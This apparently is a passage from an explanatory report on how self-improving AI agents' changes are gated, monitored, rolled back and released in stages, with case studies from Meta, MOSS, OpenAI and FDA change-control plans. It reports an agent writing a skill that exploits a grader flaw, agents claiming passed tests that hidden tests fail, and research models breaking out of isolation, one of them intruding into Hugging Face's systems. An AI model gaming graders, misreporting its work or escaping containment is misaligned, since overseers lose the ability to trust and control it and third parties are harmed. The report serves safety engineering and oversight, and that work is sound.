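Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the evolved agents separately. In one coding agent, adding one group of changes alone lowered the success rate from 69.9% to 69.1%, and adding another alone lowered it to 68.0%, but the complete agent reached 72.6%. In another agent, one group of changes performed better alone than the complete agent. A gate that tests one change at a time can therefore reject changes that would help together and accept changes that interfere with each other.

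Interactions can also affect safety. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two edits. One changes the agent's instructions to add Bob to a group that may use any bank account in the agent's memory. The other stores the details of an account in that memory. Either edit is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

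The researchers used existing self-improvement methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. None of the updates was designed as an attack. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and could still do its task with each one alone. They tested groups of three the same way, and required every smaller combination to be safe.

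| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible groups of three | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14%) | 138 | 15 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the combinations, so they don't show how common such failures are in practice. They do show that approving each change separately is not enough to prevent them.

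A gate that tests each edit on the incumbent offers some protection against dangerous combinations of edits, because the incumbent already includes the earlier ones. But it detects a dangerous combination only if one of its tasks involves both edits. One method re-evaluates the whole agent after each update, and it reduced failures on AgentDojo from 22 to 6.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten items each in memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three items of different kinds, and one more item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations only when the agent is about to use them:

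1. A map records which items have acted together and which plausibly could.
2. When an update adds an item, the system looks at nearby parts of the map for possible new combinations, and a small language model discards the implausible ones.
3. During a task, a monitor tracks which items are in use.
4. When all the items in a recorded combination are in use for the same action, the monitor checks them before the action takes effect.

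This reduced the pairwise failures from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The monitor cannot catch a combination that is missing from the map. The researchers used the same AgentDojo cases to choose how widely to search the map, so the AgentDojo result may be slightly optimistic.

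### What can limit the decline

**Hidden tests** expose changes that help only on the visible tests. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) froze each change that had done well on validation data, retrained the model, and scored it once on hidden data. Average gains remained positive on all three collections of tasks, but one change that gained 0.022 on validation data lost 0.019 on the hidden test.

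Hidden tests don't help if they use the same faulty grader. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) keeps all validation and test attempts off the machine that writes new skills. An earlier version of the system nevertheless found a flaw in a spreadsheet benchmark's grader and wrote a skill to exploit it. The same grader would have rewarded that skill on hidden tasks too. A hidden test also becomes less useful as its results influence later proposals.

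**Refreshed tests** keep a system from specializing in a fixed set. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) made the practice problems harder as its theorem-proving agents improved. Its best agent solved 45.1% of a separate hidden set, while the best agent evolved on fixed problems solved 32.0%. A proof checker judged the answers, so harder problems did not make the verdicts less reliable, as they might with a model as judge. Scores on changing tests are hard to compare, so the researchers still needed a fixed hidden set to find the best agent.

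**Verifiers of different kinds** can catch errors that repeating one check would miss. In the study of evolutionary search, rerunning a faulty scorer reproduced the inflated scores, and only a different kind of check exposed the problem. But a fixed combination of automatic verifiers is still an automatic gate, so Moser and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Requiring unanimous approval also rejects more good changes. If three independent verifiers each approve 80% of good changes, all three approve only 51%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a stricter rule that also limited losses on individual tasks kept the best candidate in six of sixteen cases, compared with fifteen under the original rules.

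**Limits on what may change** can keep a search where its proxy works. Nian and colleagues' results support allowing changes to the document codes but not to the training objective. But someone first has to find out where the proxy works, and training the full model for all 21 versions in their comparison would take about 105 hours, at five hours each. Such limits also rule out any improvement that needs a forbidden change. Permitted changes can still combine badly, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where each update was acceptable alone.

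**Outside audits** can find problems that the automatic checks were not designed to detect. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), an agent edited a prompt for classifying scientific texts, and each edit had to raise the main score and pass four other checks. An expert who reviewed the work between sessions found two problems that the loop had missed, both of which had inflated the score. In one, the prompt gave away information about the expected results, and removing it lowered the score by about 0.04. An audit depends on the auditor knowing what to look for, and the system can get worse between audits. For the agent with six test files, an audit would find one broken file after the first edit and three after the third.

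## When may a change go live without a person, and can it be undone?

Some bad changes will get past any gate, so a team also needs a way to undo them. A wrong commit may do little harm if the team can quickly restore the previous version. Wang and Qi therefore propose a rule for self-improving agents under which a change may go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the verifier to be strong enough. If either condition fails or has not been checked, a person decides.

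### Why the rule has two conditions

A stronger verifier lets in fewer bad changes, and a saved copy limits how long those changes stay. Wang and Qi argue that neither can make up for the lack of the other. Without a saved copy to restore, even a strong verifier's rare mistakes would be permanent. With a weak verifier, the platform would keep installing and removing edits without improving the agent.

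Wang and Qi's rule is stricter than the commit threshold calculated earlier. If an irreversible mistake does 100 times as much harm as a good change does good, that threshold is about 99%, so a gate could still commit the change on very strong evidence. Wang and Qi's rule would send it to a person anyway. That seems sensible, because few verifiers are reliable enough to justify 99% confidence, and the harm from a permanent mistake is hard to estimate.

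On their own company's platform, the rule gives these results:

| Change | Is the old version kept? | Is the verifier good enough? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a prompt, tool definition or skill | Yes | Yes, if its measured strength is high enough | Nobody |
| Update to the model's weights | Yes | No, because it is a model judge that can fail unnoticed | A person |
| Fine-tuning without a saved checkpoint | No | Makes no difference | A person |

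When the platform abstains, it records which condition is missing so that a person can see why the change is on hold. Wang and Qi had already built their platform when they applied the rule to it, and their experiments covered only prompt edits.

### How much a rollback restores

Wang and Qi measure three things about undoing a change:

- Re-approval is whether going back needs a new verdict from the verifier. It doesn't if the platform kept the old version and can simply write it back. Otherwise, somebody or something has to create an undo, which must pass the same gate that approved the mistake.
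- Restoration fidelity is the share of a fixed set of tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius is the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was live.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so Wang and Qi also ran the unchanged airline agent from τ²-bench twice. Only 19 of the 20 test tasks had the same outcome both times. Wang and Qi then restored the original prompt from a saved copy. In a separate test, they hid the original prompt and had a model write an edit to reverse the change, which it did three times.

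| Method | Tasks with the original outcome | Same measure for an unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | 95% | 95% |
| First regenerated undo | 75% | 98% |
| Second regenerated undo | 83% | 98% |
| Third regenerated undo | 90% | 98% |

Restoring the saved copy worked as well as it could have, because the restored prompt was identical to the original. All three regenerated undos left the agent behaving differently, but they were close rewrites of one another, so they amount to little more than one example. Wang and Qi also tested them on the 30 training tasks instead of the 20 test tasks. The gate refused all three, so the figures show what would have happened if it had let them through.

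Restoring a saved copy undoes every edit made since it was saved, including edits the team may want to keep. Suppose the spreadsheet agent's fifth edit turns out to be harmful after the gate has committed four more. Going back to the version before the fifth edit also removes the later four. Removing only the fifth leaves a combination of edits that nobody has tested, so that version has to go through the gate as a new candidate.

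### What a rollback cannot repair

Wang and Qi measured the blast radius of three approved changes by running each one separately on all 50 airline tasks. The changes altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks, compared with 8% for an unchanged agent. The average was 17 percentage points above normal variation. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score hardly changed.

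If live customers were like the benchmark's, and the agent served 1,000 of them before a rollback, the change would have given about 170 of them a different result. Roughly half of those results would have been worse. Restoring the old prompt affects only later customers. The airline has already paid any mistaken refunds, and it may have resold the seats from mistaken cancellations.

The benchmark counts only successes and failures on its own tasks, so Wang and Qi recommend tracking real side effects at the tools that cause them. If a team logged every refund and the agent version that issued it, they would at least know which customers to contact. For its first week, a new version could also draft refunds for a person to send.

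### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches. Software teams often call the early part of it a canary release. For the spreadsheet agent, it could work like this:

1. **Offline check:** The gate compares the candidate with the incumbent on confirmation data. The team saves the incumbent and makes sure that it can restore it.
2. **Small trial:** The system sends a random 5% of live tasks to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent.
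3. **Monitoring:** The team compares errors, complaints and costs for the two versions, using limits that it set before the trial.
4. **Full release:** If the candidate stays within the limits, its share rises to 25% and then to 100%, with further monitoring at each level.
5. **Rollback:** If the candidate exceeds a limit at any point, all tasks go back to the saved version, and the failed tasks go into the test suite.

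Suppose the agent handles 10,000 files a day, and users report errors a day later. If a candidate change spoils an extra 2% of files, a full release would spoil 200 more files before the first report, while a trial on 5% of files would spoil 10 more.

The trial is slow to detect such a problem, though. If the incumbent gets 90% of files right and the candidate gets 88%, the trial needs about 1,600 files under the candidate, or just over three days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The offline check can run both versions on the same files, but a live trial sends each file to only one of them, so the gate loses the advantage of pairing. A fault that affects one file in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing on the first day. If the team checks the results every hour, it needs a test that allows for repeated checks, such as an e-process.

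Rollback needs testing too. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system with written rules for recovery and rollback, but its records contain no real rollback, so nobody knows how well those rules work. The system also has a second checker in shadow mode, where it gives verdicts on real cases but can't block anything. In one set of cases, only 2 of the 518 it would have blocked should have been blocked, and running it in shadow mode revealed this without holding up the other 516.

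An agent could also earn the right to release changes alone. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent moves up a level for one class of tasks when its test results meet the requirements, and moves down automatically if later tests or live results get worse. It might move down, for example, because a new underlying model makes more unsupported claims than the old one. Similarly, under Wang and Qi's rule, a verifier's measured strength no longer counts once its model or settings change.

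### Making sure that the checks took place

Stages offer no protection if an agent can advance just by reporting that its tests passed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, only slightly more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

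*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats everything an agent reports as a claim. The system marks work as tested, reviewed or finished only if a program can verify fresh evidence tied to the current source code. A test report therefore doesn't count if the agent has edited the code since the test ran. "Proof" here means evidence that passes this check, not a mathematical proof that the program is correct.

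The experiment compared three kinds of loop on 1,800 cases with injected faults. The table shows how often work passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

| Loop | Cases |
|---|---|
| Simple loop with a fixed computing budget | 31 |
| Loop with a reviewer whose approval is not required | 14 |
| Loop that cannot continue without the evidence and the review | 2 |

The reduction from 31 to 2 is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.5. The second and third loops used nearly the same amount of compute, so most of the difference between them probably comes from making the review mandatory. The experiment used one family of models and only 24 tasks, so a few tasks could account for many of the failures.

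A team should also measure how much good work gets through, because a controller that rejects every request is useless, as *LoopSkill* (2026) notes.

### Meta's expert assistant

In September 2026, Meta described an assistant that helps its compliance experts assess products. The assistant's knowledge and procedures are in more than 200 text files, and the experts' corrections lead to edits of those files:

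1. **Diagnosis:** The system checks whether the files already contained the right answer. If they did, the procedure is at fault, and if they did not, the knowledge is incomplete. If the experts disagree with each other, the question goes to people for discussion.
2. **Editing:** Several agents draft a small edit. Another agent sees only the proposed changes and looks for problems, and a conventional program checks for faults such as broken references.
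3. **Replay:** The assistant repeats the original case with the edited files. A separate judge compares the new answer with the expert's correction, without knowing what changed.
4. **Regression tests:** The assistant answers a set of benchmark questions, to show whether the edit has broken anything that worked before.
5. **Human review:** An expert approves or rejects the edit. If it goes in, the original case joins the regression tests.

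Meta reports "zero regressions" over six weeks of development and says assessments now take minutes instead of days. It doesn't publish the number of corrections, the size of the test suite, or how many edits the tests or the experts rejected. The regression count also seems to depend on Meta's own tests, which would miss damage to anything they don't cover.

Meta says the reviewing agent can't inherit the blind spots of the agents that wrote the edit, because it doesn't see their reasoning. That removes one source of shared errors, but models given separate contexts can still make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found when they compared judges. The final human review is therefore important. Meta says an expert can review an edit in 30 seconds, but that may not be long enough to notice a subtle error.

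The changes are text under version control, so the company can restore any earlier file. Wang and Qi's rule would allow Meta to let some edits go live without a person once it had measured its verifiers, but Meta recommends keeping people involved by default in areas such as compliance and security.

### MOSS

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It collects conversations in which the assistant did badly, has a coding agent write a repair, and replays the same tasks on isolated copies of the new version. It then tells the user that an update is ready and waits for approval.

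A small trial would be awkward because a single copy of the assistant serves the user and relies on that user's stored conversations, memory and passwords. MOSS therefore replaces the whole program at once. A separate supervising program then checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, that the new version is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, the update is complete. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work.

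These checks can catch a crash but not a wrong answer, and a new version can pass them in well under a minute. A rollback also leaves the user's stored data in place, so it wouldn't remove a false memory the new version had saved.

In the one published test, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61, but three of the tasks still averaged below the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers used the same four tasks to guide the repair and to measure the result, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. They also approved the update automatically, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have spotted a bad one. In their later theoretical paper, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an update can pass all of MOSS's safeguards and still make the assistant worse at tasks it used to do well.

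### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI releases entire models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

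| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their normal work | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

Internal deployment is a big step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before taking that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Before external deployment, the company runs more tests, reviews the warnings from the internal stage, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

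Internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. According to IT Brief UK, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions. This is good evidence that the controls catch known failures, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

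OpenAI reports that on September 20, a research model found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company says a central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

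None of these figures measures how often a review wrongly lets a model through. The company is also still developing the standard of evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, as a long-term goal.

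Withdrawing a model can't reverse what it has already done. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Stopping the models ended the intrusion but did not undo it, and OpenAI afterwards tightened its requirements.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a different way to avoid reviewing every update. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how the maker of an AI-enabled device can get approval for a set of future changes along with the device itself. The maker can then introduce those changes without another submission.

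The guidance recommends that a plan contain three parts, which Innolitics reproduces from the previous version:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists its main subjects as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
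- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The protocol could require tests on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and set a minimum share of strokes that the program must find. If a retrained version falls short, the maker keeps the old one.

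Each change must follow the authorized plan and stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. Using the stroke program to look for tumors would therefore need a new submission. Any other significant change that the plan doesn't describe would generally need one too. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends limiting a plan to a few specific modifications.

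The FDA has authorized such plans under all three of its main routes to market, including premarket approval, which covers the highest-risk devices. A plan that tolerates small losses should also compare each update with earlier versions to guard against bio-creep.

This approach suits changes that people can describe in advance. For example, the team behind the spreadsheet agent could write a similar plan that lets the agent add support for new date formats if it passes a fixed set of tests. The team could not write such a plan for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, because nobody would know what tests to specify.
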